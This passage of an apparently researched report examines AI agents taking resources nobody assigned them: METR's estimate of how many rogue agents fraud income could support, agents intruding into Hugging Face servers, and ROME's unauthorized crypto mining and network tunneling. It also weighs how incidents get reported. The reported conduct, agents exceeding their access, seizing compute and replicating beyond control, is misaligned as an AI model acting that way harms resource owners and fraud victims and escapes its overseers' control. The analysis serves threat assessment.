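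The tests measure skill and don't show that a model would try to replicate unprompted. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, a January 2026 summary by the law firm CMS, notes that AISI had found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The Hugging Face agents got into real servers six months later, but they did so to learn about a test, and they kept running at OpenAI. A large share of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs.

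### How many agents could pay their own way

In 2024, METR asked how large a population of such agents could become if nobody controlled them. It started from criminal income, because criminals already make a great deal of money by methods an agent could use. METR estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for fraud by fake business email. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, lists METR's other main assumptions, that the agents could obtain many processors outside legitimate channels and that authorities probably couldn't shut down well-hidden groups of machines.

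The number of agents then depends on what each one costs to run. Luna, the San Francisco shop's agent, used about $4,000 of model calls a month, or $48,000 a year. At that price, an income of $200 million a year would support about 4,200 agents, and at a tenth of the price about 42,000. Agents that copied themselves whenever a copy would be profitable would stop near the number the income could support, as in the example of auctioned processor hours. Victims' money would be the shared resource, and a second group of agents targeting the same victims would mostly divide it further.

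Since 2024, agents have improved at the skills this would take, and the July attack showed that hundreds of them can work together for days. The poor sales of the openly run shops are weak evidence against the estimate, because METR assumed fraud and the agents running those shops sold candles and coffee. The assumption about hiding remains largely untested. Hugging Face shut out the remaining intruders on 13 July, two days after they broke in, but the intruders hadn't set up hidden machines of their own.

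In a much bolder forecast, a rogue-replication version of the scenario *AI 2027*, the first such agents appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November of that year, with 70% of them trying to earn money. These figures are part of a story, not measurements, and neither ROME nor the Hugging Face agents belonged to a population that paid for itself.

METR gave lower priority to a separate test threshold for this threat and focused instead on measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

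### Which incidents become known

An incident is documented only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and publishes it. A burst of firewall alerts or an attack on another company is hard to miss, but an agent renting a slightly larger server than it needs, or quietly using a colleague's quota, would probably look like an ordinary cost. Published cases therefore leave out most small takings, which could add up to overuse of a shared resource.

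Dramatic cases get more publicity. The ROME team's paper first appeared in December 2025, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, but the general press only picked up the story in March 2026. Axios headlined its 2026 article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, although nobody has published evidence of what the agent intended.

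Incident databases can repeat such errors. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor with partly AI-generated text. Its explanation of why ROME counts as an incident refers to a different case, a wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot. The number of entries in such a database also partly reflects press coverage.

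Even the detailed Hugging Face records don't show how often agents in general take resources nobody assigned them. METR's main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so it contains little information about agents that never found it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, but METR's "tens of thousands" could mean many more agents and so a much lower share. The agents that found the board had usually been given an impossible task, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests. Estimating how often agents take what isn't theirs in ordinary work would require counting ordinary jobs, including those in which they took nothing.
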